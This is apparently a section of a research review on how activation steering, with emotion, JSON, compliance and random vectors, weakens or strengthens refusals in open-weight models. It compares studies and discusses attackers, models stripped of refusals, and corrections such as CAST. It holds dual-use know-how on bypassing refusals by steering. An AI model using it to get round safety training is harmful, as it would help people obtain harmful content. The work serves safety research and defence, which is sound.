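Developers might use steering to make a product more helpful or its output easier for other software to read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens refusals on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. They made one vector for compliance with harmless instructions and another for writing JSON. They gave each steered model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and checked the replies with a classifier trained to recognise harmful ones.

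Steering Llama-3 8B with the compliance vector raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 requests to 154, while refusals of harmless instructions fell only from 2% to 0%. This is weak evidence about steering in general, because Xiong and colleagues made the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies and reversing the result. The vector is close to a refusal direction with the sign changed, although all the instructions used to make it were harmless.

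The JSON vector is a fairer test because it came from requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. On Llama-2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 11.5% (46 of 400 requests), an increase too large for sampling error to explain. Steering also raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 77% to 88.75%. Two other jailbreak methods succeeded on only two and three more requests out of 50.

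JSON has nothing to do with mood, so this result shows that a vector need not be emotional to weaken refusals. The reason may simply be that a JSON reply normally opens with a bracket, so it can't begin with "I can't". Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed Llama-3 8B's predictions most for the first few tokens of a reply, which fits this explanation. Asking for JSON in the prompt would help test it. If that weakened refusals as much, the format would be responsible and the vector would be only one way of producing it.

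Xiong and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. They projected the activations for harmful and harmless requests at a late layer onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between the two groups. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. The map is only rough evidence, because the technique behind it preserves which points are neighbours but distorts longer distances. The share of requests that cross the line is also a poor guide to how much harmful help a model will give, since the two shares are nearly equal even though compliance steering damaged safety more than JSON steering did.

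### Side effects beyond refusals

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured a wider range of side effects. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the steered models on 17 datasets. The datasets cover seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement.

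The researchers summarise side effects with a measure called entanglement, which covers every dataset outside the area they were trying to change:

entanglement = √[(sum of squared changes in score) / (number of datasets)]

If steering leaves two scores unchanged, raises a third by 6 points and lowers a fourth by 8, entanglement is √(100/4), or 5 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts improvements the same as losses. High entanglement therefore means steering had wide effects, which may or may not be harmful.

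Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, was among the areas that changed most. One score fell by as much as 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Testing only reasoning would therefore miss many of the side effects.

The evidence about refusals is more limited. In one set of experiments, Siu and colleagues steered the models to answer harmful requests, so the loss of refusals was intended. The clearest unintended loss came from steering Llama 3.1-8B to hallucinate less, which left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements, even though the method applied the vector only to selected prompts. Steering against hallucination also moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma's to the left, so the same aim can have opposite side effects in different models. This gives some support to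 the idea that the two joy vectors differed by accident, although both of those were on the same model.

### Whether any disturbance is enough

An even simpler account is that refusals are fragile and any strong enough steering can break them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models from several families with random vectors and found that compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%, and reports that steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect.

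This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that random directions had almost no effect on Llama 3.1-8B. They may have missed a rise in harmful compliance of 1 or 2 points, because their refusal rates varied by 2 to 3 points, and this would explain part of the difference. But a rise of 13 points would have been visible, so the models or the strength of the steering must also have mattered.

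Some meaningful vectors have effects far larger than even 13%. Steering toward high arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench by 27 points, while random directions at that strength did almost nothing. General fragility can't explain this drop, though it may explain some of the smaller changes in other studies.

### What an angle of 86.5 degrees means

Simple overlap doesn't explain the arousal result either. Sun and colleagues found that Llama's refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the plane that contains the valence and arousal axes, at an angle of 86.5 degrees. Because the cosine of 86.5 degrees is about 0.06, the refusal direction's projection onto that plane is about 6% of its full length. Valence and arousal can directly reach only this part of the refusal direction.

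The refusal direction has an overlap of −0.058 with the valence axis and −0.021 with the arousal axis. Because both are negative, steering toward pleasantness or high arousal pushes the activation slightly away from refusal. The push equals the steering strength multiplied by the overlap, so even a small overlap can matter if the steering is strong enough. With an overlap of −0.06, a strength of 0.3 moves the activation only 0.018 away from refusal, but a strength of 10 would move it 0.6, twice as far as steering directly against refusal at a strength of 0.3.

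The arousal steering on Llama was much weaker than that. At a strength of 0.30, it moved the activation about 0.006 away from refusal at each layer (0.30 × 0.021). Steering directly against refusal at the same strength moves the activation about 48 times as far, and it lowered the refusal rate to 2%. The much smaller push from arousal steering would have to be extraordinarily effective to lower refusals by 27 points by itself.

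Overlap is nearly three times as large for valence as for arousal, so it predicts the wrong order, as the output layer's token vectors did.

Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine similarity between a random direction and the refusal direction is typically about 0.016 in size (1 divided by the square root of 4,096). Arousal's overlap of 0.021 is only slightly larger, and the random directions left refusals almost unchanged, so overlap seems unlikely to explain arousal's effect. Valence's overlap of 0.058 is well above what chance would usually produce, so overlap may explain some of valence's effect.

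These figures rule out only a direct push along the refusal direction. Later layers could still convert a change in arousal into movement along that direction, as Li and colleagues suggest for their corrected vectors. Researchers could test this by steering toward high arousal at an early layer and measuring how far later activations move toward or away from refusal. A large movement would mean that the refusal direction is still involved, but that something about arousal triggered the movement.

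The angle also applies only to the plane. Whole emotion vectors extend well outside it, so the joy and anger vectors could overlap with the refusal direction far more than the two axes do. The incidental account is therefore more plausible for single emotions than for arousal. The main evidence against it for joy is that a joyful prompt also made Llama 3.1-8B more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though prompting adds no vector that could accidentally point away from refusal.

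### Why a vector's label may mislead

Researchers name a vector after the texts or task they used to make it, but it may also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. For example, when Sun and colleagues tested the refusal direction on political questions, adding it and subtracting it both made Llama agree with users less often. Agreement fell from 77.6% to 57.0% in one case and to 66.4% in the other.

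In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. The study covered 950 concepts, four ways of making a vector and five layers of Gemma-2 2B. Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break each vector into features. The feature for the named concept was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because the autoencoders can split a concept across several features or miss it. But the result is a reason to doubt that a vector called "joy" contains one clean representation of joy.

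A vector may also do different things at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector to steer a model toward four tasks, each at a different strength. One task was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, the model did only the task assigned to that strength.

This contradicts a common assumption, which is that a direction stands for a concept and that moving further along it gives more of that concept. A small calculation shows how the assumption can fail. Many networks contain neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose that three such neurons receive the steering strength x, and that a later layer combines their outputs as

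max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

At a strength of 1, the result is 0. At 2 it is 1, and at 3 or more it is 0 again. If this result controls one behaviour, the behaviour appears at a strength of 2 and vanishes by 3. Another three neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 could produce a different behaviour that peaks at 4, even though the vector's direction stays the same.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task. Adding them together steered the model toward an unrelated third task. Something similar could explain why the joy vector raised refusals even though pleasantness and high arousal each tended to lower them. The separate effects of vectors may not reliably predict their combined effect.

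Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary emotion vectors do the same. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that an average of activations is also an odd object and no more clearly represents a real feature. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the assumption as a general law, but it doesn't show that the assumption usually fails, and Hewitt accepts that it may hold for some directions.

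The evidence from emotion steering is mixed on this point. Llama's refusals fell steadily as arousal rose, as the common assumption would predict, but they rose and then fell under steering toward unpleasantness, perhaps because of broken text. The 2023 happiness result comes from a single steering strength, so it doesn't show whether the vector's effect on compliance grew along with the cheerfulness or appeared only once the steering was strong enough to have other effects too.

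## Why the studies disagree and how far the results carry across models

Emotion steering weakened refusals in some experiments and strengthened them in others. The experiments used different models, comparison texts, requests and quality checks, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | Emotion or axis | Comparison text | Requests | Refusals before steering | Effect | Output quality checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
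| 2023 experiment | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | Happiness | Not stated | AdvBench | No compliance | Full compliance | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | High arousal | Neutral comments, then mean-centred | HarmBench | 86.5% | Fewer refusals | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Six single emotions | Neutral comments | HarmBench | 86.5% | More refusals | Partly |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | High arousal | Neutral comments, then mean-centred | HarmBench | 89.5% | Fewer refusals | Yes |
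| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Joy | Neutral comments by default | TrustLLM jailbreaks | Plotted only | Fewer refusals | Yes |
| Moran Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Low valence, low arousal or high dominance | Prompts with the opposite emotional label | HarmBench | Not reported | Less risky output | Partly |

The disagreement about joy is the hardest to explain, because both studies of joy used Llama 3.1-8B, so differences between models can't account for it. Those differences may still help explain why happiness had such a large effect in the 2023 results.

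### Arousal steering on two Qwen3 models

To see whether their results held beyond Llama, Sun and colleagues fitted new valence and arousal axes for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They then steered both models along the arousal axis on HarmBench.

| Arousal strength | Qwen3-8B refusals | Qwen3-14B refusals | Qwen3-8B broken output | Qwen3-14B broken output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
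| −1.00 | 89.0% | 90.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| −0.45 | 90.0% | 91.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.45 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.00 | 87.0% | 79.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 3.00 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |

On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as on Llama, high arousal lowered refusals and low arousal raised them. Refusals fell by 22.5 percentage points in both Qwen models at the highest strength, but the result for Qwen3-14B is much more convincing because almost all of its replies were coherent. The share of its replies that were coherent and didn't refuse rose by 22 to 24 points. On Qwen3-8B, that share could have risen by about 5 to 25 points, depending on how the judge counted incoherent replies.

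Qwen3-14B, the larger model, also responded at a lower steering strength. If the researchers used 200 requests, its 10-point fall in refusals at a strength of 1.00 is larger than sampling error would explain, while Qwen3-8B's 2.5-point fall is well within sampling error.

These results make it unlikely that the arousal effect is specific to Llama. However, Sun and colleagues report no random-direction controls for the Qwen3 models, so a random push of the same size might have weakened refusals too. The Llama controls can't rule this out because they used much lower strengths. The Qwen3 tests also included no harmless requests and no single-emotion vectors. Without single-emotion vectors, we don't know whether joy raises refusals on these models as it did on Llama.

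It is also less certain that the Qwen3 axes represent arousal. Positions along them correlated with the models' own arousal ratings at 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.87 for Llama. When the researchers refitted the axes to human ratings, the old and new axes had a cosine similarity above 0.65 for arousal and above 0.90 for valence at every layer of all three models. A similarity of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so the direction of an arousal axis can depend substantially on whose ratings define it.

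### Why the same strength has different effects

Sun and colleagues write that the Qwen3 models needed about seven times the steering strength used on Llama. That figure is the ratio of the highest strengths they report, 3.00 for Qwen3 and 0.45 for Llama, but those strengths did not have equal effects. At 0.45, Llama's refusal rate was about 5%, and many of its replies were broken.

The odds of refusal, meaning the number of refusals for each reply that isn't a refusal, give a better comparison. At a steering strength of 0.30, Llama's odds fell by a factor of 4.4, from 6.4 to 1.5. At 3.00, the odds for both Qwen3 models fell by a factor of 4.2, from 8.5 to 2.0. By this measure, the Qwen3 models needed about ten times the strength for a similar effect.

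This need not mean that their refusals are ten times as robust. A model's layers rescale activations before using them, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the activation:

relative strength = (length of the added vector) / (length of the activation)

If one model's activations have a length of 10 and another's 100, a push of 3 at right angles to the activation turns it by about 17 degrees in the first model and by less than 2 degrees in the second. Qwen3's activations may simply be longer, but Sun and colleagues don't report their lengths.

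The useful steering strength also depends on how many layers researchers steer. On Llama 3.1-8B, with every vector scaled to a length of 1, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that useful strengths ran from about 1 to 8 when they steered a few layers, but from about 0.2 to 0.8 when they steered all of them.

Models also differ in how strongly they can be steered before their output degrades. Nguyen and colleagues steered three models toward refusal and measured their general knowledge. Gemma-2-9B's scores stayed stable, Llama's dropped sharply at low strengths, and Qwen3-8B's dropped sharply only at high strengths. The study used refusal vectors, but the order matches the arousal results, in which Llama produced broken text at much lower strengths than Qwen3.

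Some studies already use relative scales. Moran Sun and colleagues set the size of each push in proportion to the length of the activation, as did Anthropic's researchers in their work on Claude. This corrects for differences in activation length, but not for how much a model's activations normally vary along the arousal axis. If they vary very little, even a push of 1% of the activation's length could take the model far outside its usual range.

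*EmoRSS* accounts for this variation with a scale whose unit is one standard deviation of the model's position along the refusal direction, measured over ordinary requests. In one test, the researchers pushed activations one unit toward refusal, using the part of that direction that their chosen sparse-autoencoder features could represent. This multiplied the odds of the model opening with a refusal by 2.3 on Llama 3.1-8B and by 3.0 on Qwen3-8B. The two models responded similarly, but the test involved refusal features at one layer and did not test arousal directly.

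To compare emotion steering fairly across models, researchers could use the same unit along the arousal axis, measured over ordinary emotional text, and check it against each model's writing. If one unit made harmless stories more excited by the same amount in both models, any remaining difference in refusals would reflect the models' safety training more than the strength of the steering. Sun and colleagues scored everyday writing this way for Llama but report no matching scores for Qwen3.

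### The choice of comparison text

In Sun and colleagues' tests, joy and anger vectors both raised Llama's refusals, while steering toward high arousal lowered them. One possible explanation is that all vectors made by subtracting neutral text share an "emotional text" component that raises refusals. None of the studies proposes or tests it.

An emotion vector can be written as

v = c + d

where c is the average of all the emotion vectors and d is what sets one emotion apart from that average. Mean-centring removes c from the valence and arousal axes, but the single-emotion vectors keep it. In an invented example, c raises the log-odds of refusal by 3, joy's own part lowers them by 1, and anger's own part raises them by 1. The joy vector then raises the log-odds by 2 and the anger vector by 4. Both increase refusals, even though what is distinctive about joy reduces them.

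Researchers could test this hypothesis by subtracting the average emotion vector from each single-emotion vector, restoring the original length, and repeating the HarmBench experiment. They should also steer with the average vector by itself. If the hypothesis is right, the average vector should raise refusals, while the centred joy and excitement vectors should lower them, or at least stop raising them. If centred joy still raised refusals as much as before, the shared component would not explain the increase.

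This test needs a stronger control than random vectors, because the average vector could raise refusals for reasons unrelated to emotion. Vectors for unemotional concepts would be more informative. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) includes such vectors for contrasts like indoor versus outdoor and fast versus slow. The researchers first checked each vector by asking the steered model to describe its surroundings or pace in one word. In most cases, the answers shifted toward the intended concept. A vector that passes this check but leaves refusals unchanged is better evidence than a random vector, which may not affect the model at all.

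Emotion vectors may share a large component. *AI Mood Ring*, a blog post about displaying a model's emotions as colours, reports that its seven emotion vectors lay close together until the researchers removed the component they shared. Those vectors came from pairs of opposite prompts, such as happy and unhappy ones, so a shared component can arise even without neutral comparison text. The post does not show how that component affects refusals.

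Llama's own ratings pose a problem for the hypothesis. Averaged over the 27 emotion labels, valence is close to zero (0.05), but arousal is 0.51. Most of the emotions are fairly high in arousal, so the average vector probably also contains some arousal. If arousal lowers refusals, the rest of the shared component would have to raise them by more than arousal lowers them. That remainder might be a personal tone, or something peculiar to emotional Reddit comments.

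The joy result from Banayeeanzade and colleagues is more serious counterevidence, because their joy vector lowered refusals even though they also normally compared emotional GoEmotions comments with neutral ones. However, they placed each comment inside an instruction to pretend to be a person experiencing the emotion and to continue in the same tone. Sun and colleagues describe no such instruction. It could add something else to the vector, such as a willingness to play along with a request. Making joy vectors from the same comments with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction reverses the effect.

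Emotional requests offer little support either way. The distressed wording in *EmoRSS* moved activations toward refusal on harmless requests but barely moved them on harmful ones (−0.04 standard deviations on Llama and 0.01 on Qwen3-8B). A general effect of emotional text would probably appear on both kinds of request. The study tested only distress, so it can't separate the effect of emotional wording from that of unpleasantness. Adding equally strong expressions of delight to the same requests would help separate them.

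### Different starting points

The models in the 2023 experiment and *EmoRSS* complied with no harmful requests before steering, so neither study could detect an increase in refusals of those requests. Likewise, a study can't detect a decrease if its model refuses nothing before steering.

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Windeck, OSullivan and Jakob) reports a similar problem with testing emotion steering on a German voter-advice questionnaire. Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the statements, which left little variation for steering to change. The main result comes from Mistral-7B instead. A model that seems unaffected by steering may only have been tested on questions where its answers rarely change.

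Similar effects can also look different when measured in percentage points. In *EmoRSS*, the one-unit push toward refusal raised the share of harmless requests without a useful answer from 18.23% to 32.81% on Llama, and from 5.73% to 12.50% on Qwen3-8B. The increase in percentage points was about twice as large on Llama, but the odds of not getting a useful answer rose by a similar factor on both models, about 2.2 on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen3-8B.

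The conflict within Sun and colleagues' Llama results also looks sharper when measured in odds rather than percentage points. At a strength of 0.30, high arousal lowered refusals by 27 points, while the joy vector raised them by only 9. But joy multiplied the odds of refusal by 3.3 and arousal divided them by 4.4, so the two effects are closer in size than they look in points. Joy's increase in points was small because Llama already refused most of the requests.

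A model's starting refusal rate can hide an effect of steering or distort its size, but it can't turn an increase into a decrease. So it doesn't explain why steering toward joy raised refusals in one study and lowered them in another.

### Where the steering happens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed how much the choice of layers matters by applying the same kind of GoEmotions vector to Llama 3.1-8B in two ways.

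| Layers steered | Strength | Replies with the intended emotion | Correct emotion in self-reports | Fluency out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.55 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| Layers 16 and 17 | 5.0 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

Steering every layer produced replies that expressed the emotion about as often as steering fewer layers did, but it made the text nearly unreadable. An automatic judge can therefore rate two models' replies as equally joyful even when steering has damaged one model's other abilities far more.

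Sun and colleagues steered every layer, whereas Banayeeanzade and colleagues got their best balance of emotion and fluency from the two middle layers. This difference could partly explain why their results for joy conflict. Early layers affect how the model interprets a request, and late layers more directly affect the words it produces, so steering all of them could change refusals in ways that steering two middle layers does not. Researchers could test this directly by applying each study's joy vector at both sets of layers, using the same requests throughout.

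Broken text is a less likely explanation. WildGuard sometimes counts it as a refusal, which could have inflated the joy vector's refusal rate at a steering strength of 0.30. But refusals had already risen by 5 points at a strength of 0.10, where Llama seldom produced broken text.

### Different judges

A judge that looks for refusals measures something different from one that looks for harmful content. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses LlamaGuard 2, a Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, because a steered reply can be harmless even when it contains no refusal phrase.

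Emotional writing makes automatic scoring harder still. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steered models sometimes added an explanation when the test required only "yes" or "no", and the scoring scripts then marked valid answers as wrong. Vectors that affect the model's style more strongly could cause more of these errors.

Even capable judges can disagree. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat trained*, a blog post about cheating by Gemma-2-2B, reports a kappa of 0.44 between two judges. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge labelled half the replies as cheating, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72% of the replies. The post therefore treats its absolute cheating rates as uncertain. It also reports that 30 to 50 trials per condition were too few to reliably detect suppression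 effects smaller than about 20 points. Several of the disputed refusal effects are smaller than that.

Scoring tone and content separately would remove some of the confusion. In *The Geometry of Yes*, a study of sycophancy, a judge labels each reply as sycophantic, appropriate or a refusal, then labels its tone as warm, neutral or harsh. Researchers could apply similar labels to saved replies from the joy experiments without steering the models again. If one judge scored both sets of replies and the results still conflicted, differences in judging could not be the cause.

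### Which models researchers have tested

Many more models have emotion vectors than have refusal results. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters the public can't download.

| Family | Refusals or harmful output measured | Emotion vectors, but no known refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B, Qwen 2.5-7B, Qwen 2.5-32B |
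| Gemma | None | Gemma 2-2B, Gemma 3-4B, Gemma 3-27B, Gemma 4-31B |
| Mistral | One published example | Mistral-7B |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-20b | None |

Emotion vectors themselves seem to carry over well between models. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that vectors from Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3-27B reproduced Anthropic's clusters of related emotions. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* and *Gemotions* also set out to reproduce Anthropic's work on open-weight models, the first using Llama 3.1 and the second using Gemma 4-31B with 171,000 generated stories. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering had broadly the same emotional effects on Llama 3.1-70B, Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3-4B as on Llama 3.1-8B.

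Similar emotion vectors can affect refusals differently in different models, because the effects also depend on how each developer trained its model to refuse. Researchers have made emotion vectors for Gemma models from 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, but no published study appears to report how those vectors change refusals.

There is just as little evidence on model size. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are the only two models from the same generation that have been given the same refusal test under emotion steering. The 14B model's replies stayed coherent at a steering strength that made 17% of the 8B model's replies incoherent, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Tagliabue and colleagues steered the larger Qwen 2.5-32B with a fear vector, but they measured its choices between buttons, not written refusals.

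No test isolates the effect of model generation either. LLaMA-2-Chat dates from 2023, and later Llama models differ from it in training data and safety training as well as age. Every comparison so far between LLaMA-2-Chat and Llama 3.1-8B has also changed the steering vector or the requests. Repeating the happiness experiment on Llama 3.1-8B with the original scenarios would show whether the newer model responds differently.

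Reasoning models are mostly untested. Moran Sun and colleagues reported that some emotional states could bypass the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers. The Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether the models did so in the arousal tests. An emotion vector could change the reasoning, the final answer or both, and researchers can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

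A model's size alone does not prevent researchers from testing emotion vectors on it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) analysed and steered refusals on politically sensitive topics in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. The refusal vector was spread across many dimensions, with the ten largest making up 1.9% of its magnitude. No one appears to have published a comparable test of emotion vectors on a reasoning model of that size, or on any of the largest current open-weight models.

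## What the findings mean for models with downloadable weights

Almost every experiment on emotion steering and refusals has used an open-weight model, because researchers need access to a model's activations to steer it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the same access, and could weaken its refusals on purpose or by accident while steering for some other reason.

### Who can steer a model

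A person who downloads a model can run it on their own hardware and change any activation while it generates text. An ordinary user of a hosted model can't, because they only send text to a company's servers and receive text back. The company can steer the model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can do the same, and the customers may never find out.

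Users of a hosted model can still try emotional wording, but its effects are mostly small or inconsistent. The main exception is an instruction to be joyful, which made Llama 3.1-8B more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, a company that hosts a model can respond to misuse by detecting and disrupting it, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. The institute warned in 2026 that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. Separate filters don't help either, because a person running their own copy can leave them out.

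### What emotion adds for a deliberate attacker

Sun and colleagues compared arousal steering with steering directly against refusal, both at a strength of 0.30 on Llama 3.1-8B. The counts below assume they used 200 HarmBench requests.

| Steering | Refusal rate | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 27 |
| Toward high arousal | 59.5% | 81 |
| Directly against refusal | 2.0% | 196 |

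Arousal steering removed 54 refusals and direct steering removed 169, about three times as many. A deliberate attacker therefore gains little by steering emotions instead.

The comparison is imperfect because Sun and colleagues don't state whether they scaled the refusal direction to the same length as the arousal axis, so equal strengths may not steer the model by equal amounts. They also don't report how many replies were broken under direct steering, and some of the 196 may have been useless. Still, stronger arousal steering is not a good substitute for direct steering, because it nearly eliminated refusals only at a strength that broke many of the replies.

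Whole emotion vectors look even less useful to an attacker, since all six that Sun and colleagues tested made Llama refuse more. The 2023 happiness vector did produce full compliance, but on a much older model, and the study didn't measure how much usable help the replies contained.

An attacker may not need to steer a model, because versions without refusals may already be available to download. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names mark them as stripped of their refusals. The uploaders choose these names, so the count doesn't show how many of the models work as described. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards can be removed from released weights while capability largely remains.

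### Accidental changes in products

Emotion steering may matter more for developers who don't want to weaken refusals. If a company builds a companion app on Llama 3.1-8B and steers the character toward joy, it can't predict the effect on refusals from the published results, because one joy vector raised this model's refusals and another made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A game studio that steers a villain toward anger might get a character that refuses blunt harmful requests more often but resists disguised ones less well. A meditation app that steers its guide toward low arousal might make it decline harmless questions.

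Tests of the unsteered model would not reveal any of this, and narrow tests of the steered model can miss problems too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a steered model can pass a chosen set of benchmarks and still lose abilities outside it, and recommends testing under the conditions in which the model will be used. For a companion chatbot, those conditions include long, emotional conversations, which the refusal experiments on emotion steering have not covered.

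Small changes are also hard to detect, so a quick check before launch would catch only large ones. At an arousal strength of 0.10, Llama's refusal rate fell by only 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a developer would need to test each version on about 1,300 harmful requests, or somewhat fewer if both versions received the same ones. About 40 requests per version would be enough to detect the 27-point fall at a strength of 0.30.

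A developer also can't rely on screening vectors by their overlap with the refusal direction. Screening would catch some harmful vectors, but it would probably miss the arousal axis, which barely overlaps with that direction.

The same problem affects vectors with no emotional content. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, steered Qwen2.5-7B toward shorter answers. The model's average rate of harmful compliance across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak rose from 24.5% to 32.5%. A developer who only wanted shorter answers would have had little reason to test for this.

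Steering can also protect a model, so avoiding it altogether would rule out a possible defense. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Depending on the model and the test, steering stopped 50% to 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On one harder set of tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 39.3% to 3.1%, while the model kept about 90% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

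### Correcting a steering vector

Li and Kasneci developed CAST, a method that corrects a steering vector before a developer uses it. Both researchers also worked on the audit of nine vectors, which made its correction by removing the known refusal direction. CAST also removes one direction, but it learns which one by trial and adjustment, then stretches the corrected vector back to its original length.

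The search aims to make refusal words such as "I" and "cannot" at least as likely after harmful requests as they are without steering. It does this under two limits. The model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, and refusal words must not become more likely after harmless requests. When the model exceeds a limit, the search gives that limit more weight, so the developer doesn't have to balance the goal and the limits by hand.

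Li and Kasneci tested CAST with vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows average harmful compliance across the three vectors and seven kinds of test. Three of the seven were automated jailbreaks absent from CAST's training.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
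| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid between 13% and 45% of the damage, depending on the model. CAST undid more than 90% of the damage on Llama and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The corrected vectors kept, on average, from 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B to 113% on Llama. The refusal rate for XSTest's harmless questions rose no more than 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate.

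This result depends on the limits. When Li and Kasneci removed both for Llama's corrigibility vector, compliance with harmful requests fell only slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's safety cost comes largely from a part that can be separated from its useful part. Removing only the harmful part should return a model to its unsteered safety, but the Qwen models became safer than that, which suggests that CAST does more than remove damage. A toy example shows how this can happen. Let the second of two numbers represent refusal, and let v = (2, −1), which pushes away from refusal. If CAST removes the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, −1), the result is (0.5, 0.5), or about (1.6, 1.6) after stretching it to v's original length. The corrected vector now pushes toward refusal and keeps about four-fifths of its push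 along the first number. CAST may therefore also be adding some caution, which is useful to a developer but makes the results weaker evidence that the two parts were separate.

CAST also worked less well at high steering strengths. At a strength of 1.5, three times the strength used in training, Llama's corrected corrigibility vector still raised harmful compliance by 12.5 points in one kind of test, compared with 47.2 points before correction. CAST doesn't repair other damage from steering. At a strength of 1, the corrected vectors lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems about as much as the original vectors, which lowered it by about 6 to 7 points.

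A developer also needs to run CAST separately for each vector. Li and Kasneci tried a shortcut on Qwen2.5-7B: they averaged the directions learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought compliance below the unsteered level. CAST takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre chip for the two smaller models, so computing time shouldn't stop a company from using it.

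Nobody appears to have tested CAST on an emotion vector. It might work, because it doesn't require the damage to lie along the known refusal direction, and most of the damage from arousal probably lies elsewhere. But if high arousal itself weakens refusals, CAST could restore them only by making the character calmer, and the limit on changes to behaviour would prevent much of that.

CAST compares the steered model with the unsteered model's own refusals over their first four tokens, so it could also treat a refusal in different words as a lost refusal. A joyful character might decline warmly, as Llama did when it offered the user a hug, and CAST could push the character back toward "I can't". To prevent this, a developer would probably need to add refusals in the character's own voice to the training examples.

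### Defences built into the weights

Sun and colleagues suggest training the model so that valence and arousal are less closely linked to the probabilities of the words that begin refusals and answers. They think this might make refusals more robust to emotion, but they haven't tested it.

Training a model to separate the arousal axis from the output vectors for "I" and "Here" would probably achieve little, because most of the axis's effect on opening words probably doesn't come from its direct effect on the output layer. A more promising approach would be to add arousal vectors during training and penalise any change in the model's refusals. Developers would also have to preserve sensible responses to emotion. A question about medication doses may call for more care when the user sounds desperate, and training that cut every link between emotion and refusal could remove that caution.

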